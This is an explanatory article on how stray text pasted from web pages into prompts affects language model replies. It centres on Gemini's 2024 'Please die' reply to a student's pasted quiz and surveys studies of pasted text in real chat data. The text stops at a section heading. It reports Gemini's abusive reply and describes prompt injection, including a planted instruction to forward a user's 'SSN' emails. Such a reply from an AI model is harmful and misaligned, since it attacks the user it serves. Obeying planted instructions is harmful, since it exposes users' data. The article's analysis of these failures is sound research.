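# Copy-paste debris in ordinary prompts and its effect on language model behaviour

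## What copy-paste debris is and how a model reads it

Copy-paste debris is text or formatting that a person unintentionally includes when copying something into a prompt (the message they send to a chatbot). Much of it comes from web pages. A student who copies a quiz question from a course platform into ChatGPT or Gemini tends to pick up whatever the page displays around the question, such as a button's label, the number of points, or words run together without spaces. The language model behind the chatbot then generates a reply to all of the pasted text, including the debris.

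Below is an invented question, roughly as a student would see it on a course page.

```
Question 7 (1 point)               [> Listen]

The Moon's gravity is the main
cause of ocean tides.

   ( ) True          ( ) False
```

The student copies it, types a few words above it and sends this:

```
is this right? keep it short
Question 7 (1 point)
Listen
The Moon's gravity is the maincause of ocean tides.
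TrueFalse
```

The student meant to send the typed line, the statement about tides and the two answer options. The other fragments are debris.

| Fragment | What it was on the page | Kind of debris |
|---|---|---|
| "Question 7" | The heading of the item | Interface text |
| "(1 point)" | The value of the item | Scoring note |
| "Listen" | The label of a button that plays the question aloud | Interface text |
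| "maincause" | Two words on either side of a line break | Broken layout |
| "TrueFalse" | Two options with a gap between them | Broken layout |
| The space in "Question 7" | A no-break space, which keeps the word and the number on one line | Invisible character |

"TrueFalse" is an awkward case because the student needs both words, and the only debris is the missing space between them. A filter that deleted every odd-looking fragment would delete part of the question.

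### Four kinds of debris

The stray "Listen" probably comes from a text-to-speech button. Brightspace, a course platform from D2L, can run a text-to-speech tool named ReadSpeaker. According to the University of South Dakota's *ReadSpeaker for D2L*, the tool's button appears above course content and on each quiz question. Kutztown University's help pages describe the same icon, which reads out the question and the answer options. Someone who copies ten questions from such a page can easily copy "Listen" ten times. All this is interface text: button labels, menu entries, headings and tags that help a visitor use a page and make little sense away from it.

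Scoring notes give a question's value or time limit. Moodle, another course platform, displays the maximum marks to the left of each question, according to UCL's *Moodle quiz description template*. Quiz sites can add much more. In one item of *TRUE OR FALSE*, an eighth-grade quiz on the site Wayground, Pojas asks whether listening and hearing are the same. The item is twelve lines long. Three lines contain the statement and its two options, and the other nine contain the item's number, a type label, "10 sec • 1 pt" and five American curriculum codes under the word "Tags".

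Broken layout occurs because many of the spaces and line breaks a reader sees on a web page exist only in the browser's layout rules. Copying keeps the characters but often drops those rules, so line breaks can vanish, neighbouring words can merge, or odd spaces can appear where a column used to be.

Invisible characters are harder for the student to catch before pressing send. The raw source of a guide to online quizzes from the University of Northern British Columbia (UNBC), for example, contains no-break spaces after several sentences. These look like ordinary spaces but have a different character code. Software can also add characters. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fixed a bug in its coding tool Claude Code that could insert stray escape sequences into the prompt during a paste. Escape sequences are codes that control a terminal window, and users normally never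 see them.

Researchers who study untidy prompts mostly use two broader terms, "perturbation" and "distractor". A perturbation is a change to a prompt that leaves the task and its correct answer the same. A distractor is text in the prompt that the task does not need. Fusing "True" and "False" into one word is a perturbation that adds no distractor, while pasting "Listen" above the question is a perturbation that adds one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, tested five kinds of accidental noise: speech-recognition errors, scanning errors, bad grammar, typing errors and irrelevant content. They did not treat web-page debris as a separate category, but it overlaps with several of the five.

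### From pasted text to reply

The path from the message box to the reply has three steps, and debris enters at the start of it.

First, a program cuts the message into tokens, units such as "a word or piece of a word" (OpenAI Model Spec, October 2025 version). Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model converts that number into a vector, a long list of values it can calculate with. Common words are often single tokens. A fused word like "maincause" may become two familiar pieces or several less helpful ones, depending on the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues suggest that this kind of splitting is one reason scanning errors, which corrupt letters inside words, reduce accuracy more than speech-recognition errors, which tend to leave words whole, at similar error rates. A no-break space can also produce different tokens from an ordinary space, and a handful of rare tokens can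 cause strange output by themselves.

Second, the application wraps the message in a chat template, a set of hidden markers that show which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose software library many developers use to run open models, describes two chat models built on the same base model. The template for one puts a marker before and after each user message, while the template for the other puts a speaker label before every message. Using the wrong markers with either model would make its performance drastically worse, according to the guide. Many templates also add a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering, because a chat model still works by continuing a sequence of tokens, as it did before it was trained for conversation.

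The third step is sampling. Given everything so far, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that ends the reply. For the tides question the model might put 90% on "Yes", 8% on "True" and spread the remaining 2% over the rest of its vocabulary (these numbers are invented). If *x* is the whole wrapped prompt and the reply consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of that exact reply is a product:

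P(reply | *x*) = p(*y*₁ | *x*) × p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × p(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

Every token of debris is part of *x*, so in principle "Listen" can alter every factor in the product, though the change is probably tiny in most cases. When a system samples tokens from these probabilities, the same prompt can produce different replies, and a single unlikely token can matter because all later probabilities depend on it. Some systems always take the most likely token, which removes most of this variation, but public chatbots generally keep some randomness.

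### Why the model cannot tell typing from pasting

None of these steps records how a character got into the message box. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set out the general problem formally. In their framework a function *E* turns each token into its vector, and the model *f* turns the sequence of vectors into probabilities for what comes next:

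*f*(*E*(*x*₁), *E*(*x*₂), …, *E*(*x*ₙ)) → probabilities

They also give each position *j* a provenance variable *R*ⱼ, which is "trusted" if the application's developer wrote that part and "untrusted" if it came from the user. *R*ⱼ does not appear inside the brackets, and all tokens go through the same *E*, whoever supplied them.

Pant and colleagues write about developers and attackers, but their reasoning also applies if the two values of *R*ⱼ are "typed" and "pasted". Suppose one student types the tides message by hand, including its fused words, and another pastes it. If the characters and the rest of the conversation are identical, the model computes exactly the same probabilities for both. The chat template does not separate the two cases, because its user marker covers the whole message. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) makes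 the same observation about real products, where an interface may detect which text the user pasted but the model usually receives one undivided block.

There are recent exceptions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a rule, extended to free users in June 2026, that turns any paste of more than 10,000 characters into an attachment. The pasted part of the tides message has about 90 characters, so a student would need to paste more than a hundred such questions to reach the limit. Panthi and colleagues report that Claude Code's chat box in the VS Code editor now marks any paste of more than 800 characters or two line breaks so that the model can distinguish it from typing. The quiz question has three line breaks, so it would be marked. But the mark would go around the entire paste, including both "Listen" and the statement about tides. This would separate the student's words from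 the page's words, but not the question from the debris.

The model can only infer from the text itself what was pasted. A line containing only "Listen", just below "Question 7 (1 point)", looks a lot like part of a web page, and a model trained on web pages has plenty of evidence for recognising it. But models can get this wrong. All 20 models that Panthi and colleagues tested sometimes returned a remark the user had typed as if it were part of the pasted text.

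OpenAI's Model Spec has an odd consequence for debris. Quoted text in a user's message carries no authority under it, while any instruction in unquoted plain text counts as a candidate for the model to follow. Few students put quotation marks around a pasted quiz. Read literally, then, "Listen" is a one-word command from the user. The same document directs the model to look past literal wording to what the user wants, and mentions people who paste nothing but an error message and hope for an explanation, so a sensible model should have no trouble with the button label. It still has to work this out from context. (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a later revision of the Spec, from August 2026, whose main changes concern other subjects.)

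### Two outcomes to keep apart

Debris could change a model's behaviour in two ways. It could lower ordinary quality, so that over many prompts the model gets slightly more answers wrong or words them worse. It could also contribute to an anomalous output, meaning a reply far outside what the model normally gives to such a request, rather than an ordinary wrong answer. An example of an anomalous output is the hostile message that Google's Gemini sent to a student who had pasted in quiz questions.

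Most of the experimental evidence concerns the quality of ordinary answers. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, added noise and counted correct answers. The accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, now a very old model, fell by between 2.5% and 8.2% depending on the noise. These results do not show that the Gemini incident was a more extreme case of the same effect.

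A multiple-choice test scores answers only as right or wrong, so it would count a stream of abuse the same way as a mistaken "C". Sample size is a bigger problem. If a model produced an anomalous output once in 100,000 such prompts, a run of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of containing any. Seeing none in 1,000 independent trials rules out, at the usual 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 0.3%, which would be unacceptably high for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

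A drop in accuracy means that probability has moved between plausible answers, such as from "True" to "False". An insult is a continuation that almost never occurs, and its probability could rise, fall or stay the same while accuracy drops. Debris might also raise the chance of abuse from one in ten million to one in a million without affecting accuracy, and no ordinary benchmark would detect the change. Both effects may have a common cause, for instance that messy prompts are less similar to the model's training data. That hypothesis is reasonable, but it needs its own evidence.

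Conversely, a single hostile reply to a messy prompt does not show that debris makes models less accurate. It does not even show that the debris caused the hostility, since pasted quizzes often contain some debris and nearly all of them get normal replies.

### Accident and attack

Debris is easy to confuse with prompt injection, in which someone deliberately plants instructions in text a model will process. OpenAI's page on how AI agents handle links describes attackers who put instructions in web content to override what the model should do, such as by telling it to send them the user's address. Both debris and injected instructions can enter a prompt through pasted text. In one Model Spec example, a user pastes in an article of productivity tips and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article's last line is a request to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward the matches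 to a stranger. The approved response drafts the summary, does not search the email, and asks whether the user wanted that last part or copied it by accident.

Copy-paste debris and prompt injection also share a weakness in the design of language models. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) traces prompt injection through documents to the lack of a reliable boundary between instructions and data, since both are natural language in the same input. According to the survey, role labels and separators help but do not create a hard security boundary. The same explanation applies to a quiz pasted into a prompt, although no attacker is involved.

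People who write injection attacks test different wordings and keep whatever works, whereas "(1 point)" contains no instruction and nobody chose it for its effect on a language model. The success rate of injection attacks therefore measures how often models obey planted commands, and is very weak evidence of how they respond to a point value. Wang and colleagues also distinguished their work from research on adversarial prompts, which people design to make a model fail. They said they wanted to reproduce errors that occur naturally in use.

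Developers are also likely to miss problems caused by copy-paste debris when they test a model before release. Much of this testing is red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for inputs that make a model behave badly. Testers tend to write what a hostile or reckless user might write, such as requests for dangerous information, manipulative role-play or planted commands. They are unlikely to try a homework question about tides with a stray "Listen" above it, and if they tried it once or twice, they would almost certainly get a polite answer to the question.

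## The case report: Gemini's hostile reply to a pasted quiz

In November 2024 a graduate student in Michigan was using Gemini, Google's chatbot, for coursework on ageing and elder abuse. He pasted in two true-or-false items, and Gemini replied with insults that ended in "Please die." His sister posted screenshots and a link to the conversation on Reddit, and news outlets reported it within days. Copies of the full conversation survive, so readers can check exactly what the student sent.

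### Twenty messages

The shared transcript, Gemini's *Challenges and Solutions for Aging Adults* (2024), contains 20 user messages. In the first eight, the student mostly pasted paragraphs and asked Gemini to reword or extend them. After that he alternated between short essay questions and quiz items, several of them about types of abuse. These repeated much the same answer options in a different order: hitting or shoving, neglecting someone's hygiene, misusing their money, and harassment or verbal intimidation.

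Gemini made at least one ordinary mistake during the conversation. When the student pasted a question about psychological abuse, it chose the misuse of money over harassment. Nine messages later, it gave the same option as the answer for financial abuse.

Six quiz items before the last message contained obvious debris. Each had a line such as "Question 5 options:", and three also had the fused answer "TrueFalse". Gemini answered all six normally.

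The last message was messier. This is its layout, with the two quiz statements paraphrased in square brackets:

```
[Many US children live with a grandparent, about a
 fifth of them without their parents]
Question 15 options:
TrueFalse
Question 16 (1 point)
Listen
[a long run of blank lines]
[People's social networks grow as they age]
Question 16 options:
TrueFalse
```

The student had apparently selected too much of the page and copied two quiz items at once. He added no text of his own, as with the six earlier items. The point value and the word "Listen", probably the label of a text-to-speech button, appear nowhere else in the conversation.

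Gemini's reply ignored both items. It began "This is for you, human. You and only you." It then told the student that he was not special, important or needed, and called him a burden on society and a stain on the universe. It ended with "Please die" on a line of its own, followed by "Please."

Most press accounts left out the debris. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, wrote that the abuse came after the student brought up parentless households. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* gives a similar account. Neither article mentions the point value or the stray "Listen", possibly because the shared page hid part of the last message until a reader expanded it.

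The student said he had done nothing to provoke the reply. The transcript is consistent with this, since none of the 20 messages contains a request for abuse, role-play or a hostile character. In CBS News Detroit's *Michigan college student who was told to "please die"*, he said he had used Gemini several times before without problems.

### Google's explanation, or lack of one

In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Google said that "large language models can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and that this was an example. It added that the reply broke its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar outputs.

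"Non-sensical" is a strange word for this reply, because its sentences were grammatical and stayed on one theme. The student's sister said she had never seen anything so malicious and so clearly directed at the reader. A fluent personal attack may have a different cause from gibberish.

Google told Information Age that the incident appeared to be isolated and specific to this conversation, and that it was working to stop people from sharing or continuing the chat while it investigated. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* quotes almost the same statement from Google's account on X. Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot tells user to 'please die'* reports that Google investigated and found no systemic problem, but could not rule out a malicious attempt to elicit the reply.

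Google did not name a cause in any of these statements and does not appear to have published one since. It also did not answer CBS News' questions about whether a user could manipulate Gemini into such a reply. It did not explain how it had searched for similar cases, so it is hard to judge the claim that the incident was "isolated".

The fix is equally unclear. Google said that Gemini had safety filters against violent or disrespectful content, so presumably the model generated the abuse and the filters failed to block it. Google could have prevented a repeat by tightening the filters alone, without finding out why the model wrote the text.

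### How incident databases record the case

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the case as *Incident 845*. The entry gives the date as 13 November 2024, links to the conversation and attaches two news reports. An automatic classifier filed it under "exposure to toxic content" and marked it as unintentional. The "unintentional" label comes from a general scheme for sorting AI risks and is not a finding about what the student or Google did.

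*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses the case as one of its opening examples. It compares AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to US investors, and finds that filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, mentioned this type of harm both before and after the incident. A language model coded each incident from its database record and the attached news articles.

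Both classifications cover who was harmed and the kind of harm, but neither has a category for the form of the prompt. Someone searching these databases for bad replies to pasted text would therefore miss even this case unless they opened the transcript. The records could contain other similar cases.

### Five explanations

One explanation is that the debris made the last message so unlike a normal request that the model's behaviour became unreliable. HotHardware's *Google Gemini Goes Evil, Tells Student 'You're A Burden, Please Die'* called the message "a confusing prompt", and Tom's Guide reported that unnamed experts had suggested a misreading of the user's input as one possible cause. A post on Google's developer forum, *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die."*, argues more specifically that the extra text from the test page revealed that the student was cheating,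 and that Gemini responded to the cheating, which the poster considered appropriate.

The six earlier items are evidence against the simplest version of this idea. "TrueFalse" had already appeared three times without causing trouble, and the question numbers had shown that the text came from a quiz long before the last message. Debris could still have caused the hostile reply, but the cause would have to be something new in the last message, such as "Listen", the point value, the long gap or the two items together.

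One possible explanation is that the reply picked up the subject of abuse from the conversation. Niusha Shafiabady, a computational intelligence researcher at the Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that Gemini had produced content based on the conversation's negative theme. A reader commenting on Morales's *Gemini AI tells the user to die* thought the reply looked like an example of abuse aimed at an older person, with the introduction and quotation marks missing. Later experiments show that words from a prompt sometimes carry over into replies, and "burden on society" would fit a lesson on elder abuse quite well. But neither item in the last message is about abuse, and the message before it asked for definitions of three kinds of attention.

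To get around that difficulty, a commenter in *The Machine Snaps* (2024), a MetaFilter discussion, suggested that the start of the conversation might have dropped out of Gemini's context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. This would have left the answer option about harassment at the very top, where the model treated it as an instruction. The commenter partly retracted this within the hour, and the transcript makes it implausible. The option last appears about 200 words before the hostile reply, but Gemini had earlier followed a request in the first sentence of a message of more than 500 words, so its window was evidently much longer than 200 words.

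**The exchange resembled fiction in which a machine snaps.** Models learn from many stories, including some about machines that turn on people. Some online commenters thought that a long series of curt demands to a patient AI looked like the opening of such a story. HotHardware compared the reply to Agent Smith, the program that despises humanity in *The Matrix*. A commenter in *The Machine Snaps* suggested that the model was imitating forum regulars who abuse students for posting their homework.

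The word "human" is the best evidence for the fictional version, because people rarely address each other that way. The twelfth message may also be relevant, because it includes pasted coursework whose narrator says "I cannot personally feel emotions". That line looks like something a chatbot wrote earlier, so an AI talking about its own nature was already part of the conversation. This evidence is suggestive at best, since almost any striking reply will resemble some story.

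**Someone slipped in a hidden instruction.** Al-Sibai's *Google's Gemini Chatbot Explodes at User, Calling Them "Stain on the Universe"* reports two versions of this theory. The student might have used a "Gem", a custom persona for Gemini, or inserted a message and then hidden it. MSPoweruser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die* mentions file uploads as another route, and speculation that someone had edited the conversation. Some readers took "Listen" as a sign that the student had given Gemini a secret audio command, but the button label explains the word much better.

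There is no direct evidence of a hidden instruction, and the student denied inciting the reply. Google neither blamed nor cleared him. The visible text cannot confirm or rule out a hidden instruction, because the instruction would not appear in it.

**A rare bad sample surfaced.** Because of random sampling, a service that sends enough replies will eventually send some terrible ones. Google's remark about nonsensical responses comes closest to this explanation. If a chatbot sent 100 million replies a day and one in a billion were abusive, whatever the prompt (both numbers are invented), someone would receive an abusive reply about every ten days. The reply's fluency is consistent with this explanation, because once the model has written "This is for you, human", more hostility is a fairly natural continuation.

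These explanations would imply different results if someone could send many copies of the conversation to the same version of Gemini, changing one part at a time. The table shows how each change should affect the rate of hostile replies under each explanation. The entries for the fourth explanation are for copies that still include the hidden instruction.

| Explanation | Debris removed | Abuse topic replaced | Earlier turns removed |
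|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual input | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Topic leaked | Little change | Falls | Falls |
| Machine-snaps fiction | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| Hidden instruction | No change | No change | Falls only if the instruction was in those turns |
| Rare bad sample | No change | No change | No change |

Removing the earlier turns would not separate the second explanation from the third, since both depend on those turns, but replacing the topic would. The simplest way to test the fourth explanation, a hidden instruction, is to send the visible conversation unchanged, without any persona or attachment. If a hidden instruction was responsible, the hostile replies should disappear.

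The explanations can also be true together. For example, the debris might matter only after a long conversation about abuse, in which case removing either one would lower the rate of hostile replies. Every explanation involves some randomness, but only the fifth claims that this prompt was no more dangerous than any other. Testing that claim would take a very large number of replies, a problem discussed in a later section on test design.

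### The limits of a single case

The incident does establish that a major chatbot, with its filters running, could produce this reply after this kind of input. Developers who assumed that a homework question could never lead to a death wish now have a counterexample. (A hidden instruction would weaken it, but nobody has produced one.)

The case report cannot establish that debris caused the hostile reply. That would require knowing how often the same model produced hostile replies to the same conversation without the debris, and nobody has published that number. The fact that the reply came after the debris is poor evidence. If a tenth of all homework prompts contained debris, about a tenth of the hostile replies to homework would follow debris even if it had no effect.

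The six normal answers don't show that the debris was harmless either. Even if they were independent trials with identical debris, six successes would rule out only failure rates above about 39%, at 95% confidence. If debris has any effect, the actual failure rate is surely far lower.

It is also hard to estimate how often Gemini produces hostile replies like this one. The public heard about this conversation because of how it ended, and people rarely share pasted quizzes that Gemini answered correctly. Other users may have received hostile replies and not reported them, and filters may have blocked some replies before anyone saw them. One famous case is compatible with a rate of one in a million or one in ten billion.

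### Attempts to reproduce it

No one has documented sending the same 20 messages in a fresh conversation and getting a similar reply. The closest case came two days after the incident, when users on X continued the shared chat. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, one user answered the hostile message with "But I don't want to", and Gemini's draft replies included one that urged the user to die anyway. Another user reported that such replies occurred "pretty often if you have 1 trailing space" and that waiting a while or switching accounts stopped them.

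PPC Land described this as independent verification, which is too generous, because the hostile reply was already in the chat and a model tends to continue in the manner of its own earlier turns. In *LearnLM Becomes Toxic If Its Previous Responses Are Edited to Be Toxic*, a user rewrote another Google model's replies as abuse, and the model then produced more. The experiments on X therefore tested whether Gemini would continue being hostile, not whether a pasted quiz could make it hostile in the first place.

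The trailing space is still interesting because it could be invisible debris, but nobody published counts with and without it. PPC Land's article is also inconsistent about the drafts. It says in one place that all three were harmful and in another that the third offered crisis resources. A later forum post, *Trailing space deterministic, comfirmed A/B test*, attributes a change in a newer Gemini model's output to a trailing space. The model was listing objects in a photograph, and the change was that three of them went missing from most runs.

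Other users asked Gemini why it had happened. According to PC Gamer, its reply gave "a temporary glitch or error in the AI's processing" as a possible cause. That answer has no value as evidence, because a new chat has no record of the calculations behind an old reply.

Google was in a much better position than outsiders to investigate. It presumably had the exact input, including any invisible characters, attachments and custom settings, and knew which model version produced the reply. Outsiders had only the visible text, and Google said it was disabling the option to continue the shared chat.

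### Later cases

Gemini has produced other anomalous outputs since, but no comparable case with pasted quiz material seems to be on public record. The most similar in tone came in 2025, when Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a bug during a coding session and began to insult itself. PC Gamer counted 86 repetitions of "I am a disgrace". A news report in the AI Incident Database links this to the 2024 case, although the earlier abuse was aimed at the user. The report also quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, who this time named a type of fault, an "annoying infinite looping bug".

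*Anomalous Tokens on Gemini 3.0 Pro* describes a stranger reply from a newer model. The author was writing software documentation and, late in a long conversation, asked for manual installation instructions. Gemini returned a jumble of repeated phrases and fragments in several languages. The reply was senseless but not hostile, and the author does not mention any pasted debris.

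## How often pasted text and debris appear in real prompts

Nobody seems to have published the share of homework prompts that contain copy-paste debris, which is one reason the Gemini case is hard to interpret. Researchers have counted related things, including typing errors, copied exercise text and screenshots. Their figures suggest that pasting is common, at least among students, but are little help in estimating how much debris comes with it.

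### Noise in general

The easiest figure to misread comes from Wang and colleagues. Alongside their accuracy experiment, they had GPT-4 look for noise in 500 messages from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. It found typing errors, grammatical mistakes or content unrelated to the main question in more than 40% of the messages.

The 40% includes messages with just one misspelled word, and most such words probably come from people typing quickly, so it doesn't measure the rate of debris. Only the unrelated content category resembles a stray "Listen", and it could just as well cover a remark about the user's day. Some debris may also be in the other categories, since GPT-4 could easily have labelled "maincause" a typing error. The debris rate in these 500 messages could therefore be close to zero or quite substantial. ShareGPT is also an odd sample, because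 few people would bother to share a string of pasted quiz questions.

### What students paste

Student logs are more informative, because researchers can compare a prompt with the course material. *Patterns of Student Help-Seeking When Using a Large Language Model-Powered Programming Assistant* (Sheese, Liffiton and colleagues, 2023) examines 2,591 queries that 49 students in an introductory course sent over 12 weeks to CodeHelp, a tool that answers programming questions without giving away the solution. Students used a form with separate boxes for code, error messages and a description of the problem. The researchers compared each description with every exercise in the course and called it substantially copied if at least 80% of it matched the text of a single exercise.

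By this measure, students had copied 14% of the 2,082 queries left after repeats were removed. Of the 49 students, 31 did so at least once, and six did so in more than half of their queries. Students often added only "How do I" before the exercise text. One query begins "how do I Write a fruitful function", with the capital W left over from the exercise. In 8% of queries the description was empty or shorter than ten characters, so the tool received little except code or an error message, which the student had presumably pasted.

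The 80% rule can miss pastes that contain a lot of debris. Only about two-thirds of the pasted tides question would match the exercise text, so the rule would class it as not copied. CodeHelp's exercises were probably longer, which makes the problem smaller, but the 14% figure may still leave out some of the messiest pastes.

Wazan, Taj and colleagues (2023), in *How to Design and Deliver Courses for Higher Education*, examined 610 exam answers by 71 students at universities in the United Arab Emirates and France. The students could use ChatGPT if they handed in the conversation. They did not use it for 44% of the answers, and they asked it several questions for 35%. When they asked only one question, they mostly pasted it from the exam, and they reworded it in 19 cases. Subtracting the other groups leaves roughly 100 answers for which students pasted a single question unchanged, about five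 times as many as those for which they reworded it. The true number of pastes may be higher, because a student who asked several questions could have started by pasting the exam question.

The teacher scored each answer on a four-point scale of ChatGPT use, which does not record whether question numbers or marks were pasted in too. Both studies are also small and date from ChatGPT's first months, when students were still learning how to use it.

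### Pasted text in WildChat

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger public collection of real conversations. The researchers offered free access to ChatGPT's models on a public website in exchange for permission to publish the chats. The first full release contains just over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and later releases are several times larger.

Message lengths suggest that users paste a lot. The average user message has 296 tokens in WildChat, compared with 94 in ShareGPT and 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat's standard deviation is 1,609 tokens, more than five times the average, so a minority of enormous messages must be pulling the average up. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports single messages of up to 700,000 characters in a later release of WildChat. The researchers read the 200 longest and found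 mainly attempts to get around the model's rules, coding requests, and writing tasks with large blocks of pasted text or code.

The length of a prompt is a poor guide to how much debris it contains, though. A pasted novel chapter can have none, and the tides question is full of it despite being short.

Panthi and colleagues searched for messages in which a block of text that looks pasted is followed by the user's own request. They applied fixed rules to the first messages of English conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which gave 64,229 candidates, and a language model classified 20,348 of these as matching. Two people then read a random 100 of the 20,348, and both accepted 89. Applying that rate to all 20,348 gives about 18,100 messages, with a lower bound of 16,557 at 95% confidence.

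These numbers show that the shape occurs often enough to study. Panthi and colleagues stress that they are not a prevalence estimate, because the rules selected the candidates and neither collection records what users pasted. The search covered only first messages with text after the pasted block, so it would also have missed Gemini's hostile exchange, in which the Michigan student pasted his last two quiz items 19 messages into the conversation and added nothing.

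WildChat contains quiz material. Kim and colleagues sorted 450 prompts about security and privacy by theme, and about 43 fell into a group made up largely of exam or certification-style multiple-choice questions. They had drawn equal numbers from nine topics, so this is not a rate for WildChat as a whole. They also warn that people who found the website were probably more interested in technology than most, and such users may paste more code and fewer quizzes than ordinary students.

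### Screenshots in support tickets

The clearest description of interface text in real requests comes from customer support. *CirrusBench* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI support agents on tasks built from a cloud-computing service's real tickets. Of its 1,500 main tasks, 771 (51.4%) contain at least one image. Because the test is for models that read only text, the researchers used software to extract any writing from the images.

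That software does not filter out irrelevant text. Yu and colleagues report that screenshots frequently include the time, the battery level, navigation bars and irrelevant background logs, all of which end up in the prompt next to the error message. A customer who photographs an error includes this text unintentionally, as the student did with "Listen".

The share of tasks with debris may be lower than 51.4%, because that figure counts all tasks with images, and some images may contain only the error. The figure also depends on the decision to turn images into text, which would be unnecessary for a model that can view images directly. Support customers have an unusually good reason to send screenshots, so the proportion would probably be much lower among chatbot users in general.

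### How data cleaning hides pasted text

Most studies of real conversations discard some of them before counting anything. The reasons are usually sensible, but pasted text is probably concentrated in the discarded conversations.

Researchers often remove long messages before they analyse a set of prompts. Kim and colleagues removed every prompt of more than 7,000 characters, because none of the security questions they had seen in a trial reading was longer. Together with a filter for known rule-breaking prompts, this cut their set from 2.3 million to 1.7 million. For their experiments on why models behave as they do, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, kept only WildChat transcripts of between 400 and 8,000 characters, because long transcripts cost more to investigate and short ones tend to get generic replies. The lower limit would also exclude short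 messages that contain debris, such as the tides message, which has about 120 characters.

Researchers also remove near-duplicates. WildChat contains large families of automated prompts, such as those from image-generation bots, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found many identical templates there for jobs such as translation. Without some limit, a few programs could dominate the results, so Karvonen and colleagues kept at most five prompts with the same first 100 characters. But two pastes from one website can begin with the same long menu, and the 100-character rule would treat them as copies. The CodeHelp researchers removed 509 of their 2,591 queries as repeats. If students resubmitted copied questions more often than their own, the 14% figure is too low.

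Some studies filter conversations by the form of their messages. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) excluded WildChat conversations tagged as too ambiguous to categorise. Two partly copied quiz items with no request might well receive that tag. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) searched for Python code inside formatted blocks labelled with the language. Code pasted straight from an editor normally has no such label, so the search missed conversations with unlabelled code unless they also contained a labelled block.

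Attachments are another gap. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations but excluded any with attached files, which its software could not process. Since ChatGPT now turns very long pastes into attachments, the same exclusion would remove those pastes from newer data. Outsiders cannot fill the gap because the traffic is private. OpenAI has tried WildChat as a public substitute for predicting misbehaviour, but Zhao and colleagues removed web addresses, names and phone numbers from it before release to protect users' privacy. Stray links are a common kind of debris, so WildChat is missing some of the evidence.

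Cleaning a dataset can make debris look rarer or more common. For example, removing a million automated prompts that contain no debris would raise the share of remaining prompts that do. Nobody can work out the overall effect without counts from before and after each cleaning step.

### Counting debris directly

No published study appears to have counted button labels, menu text or scoring notes in real prompts. A rough count should be fairly easy, because course platforms repeat the same strings on millions of pages and *WildVis* (2024) describes a free tool that can search WildChat for exact phrases. In a count made for a different purpose, Zhao and colleagues found seven popular prompts for getting around a model's rules almost 10,000 times in total, often as exact copies of versions that circulate online.

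A search for debris could start with strings like these:

| String | Likely source | Where else it might occur |
|---|---|---|
| "Question 16 options:" (any number) | Quiz page, as in the Gemini conversation | Hardly anywhere |
| "10 sec • 1 pt" | Quiz on Wayground | Hardly anywhere |
| "TrueFalse" | Two answer options that lost their gap | Program code |
| "(1 point)" | Scoring note | A quiz that a teacher is writing |
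| "Listen" alone on a line | Text-to-speech button | Song lyrics or a script |

The last column is the reason for checking a sample by hand. A teacher who asks a chatbot to improve a quiz may want the point values in it, in which case they are not debris. Reviewers also need to read some messages that the search did not match, to see what it missed. If *N* is the number of messages, *M* the number of matches, *p* the share of matches that are really debris, and *q* the share of the other messages that contain debris, then:

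rate = (*M* × *p* + (*N* − *M*) × *q*) / *N*

Suppose a search of one million messages returns 2,000 matches and reviewers accept 90% of them (all these numbers are invented). That makes 1,800 messages with debris, or 0.18%. The reviewers then read 1,000 random messages from the rest and find no debris. As with rare replies, a clean sample of 1,000 is still consistent with a *q* of up to about 0.3%. At that upper limit, the search would have missed about 3,000 messages with debris, more than the 1,800 it found, and the total rate would be 0.48%.

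Kim and colleagues had the same problem because security questions are also rare in WildChat. They used keywords to gather enough examples for a test set, and their classifier missed 14% of the security questions in it. They then read 500 rejected prompts on which two of their models had disagreed, and found 48 more security questions that the classifier had missed. Someone counting debris could concentrate on unmatched messages that look like quiz questions, as long as they corrected for the uneven sampling in the final calculation.

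A university with the full course pages on file could improve on the CodeHelp method by comparing each student's message with the whole page as well as with the exercise. Text that matches the page but not the exercise is very likely debris, and text that matches neither is probably the student's own. Fused words and odd spaces would need a separate check.

Researchers could also record the pasting itself. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) logged participants' copy and paste actions while they did tasks such as planning a trip with a chatbot. Those who relied on it heavily usually copied or pasted five or six times within a minute, compared with one to three times for those who relied on it less. The study focused mainly on text that people took from the chatbot, but a similar log of text pasted into the chatbot, kept with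 the students' consent, could capture each paste exactly, including its invisible characters.

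## Experiments that change only the formatting

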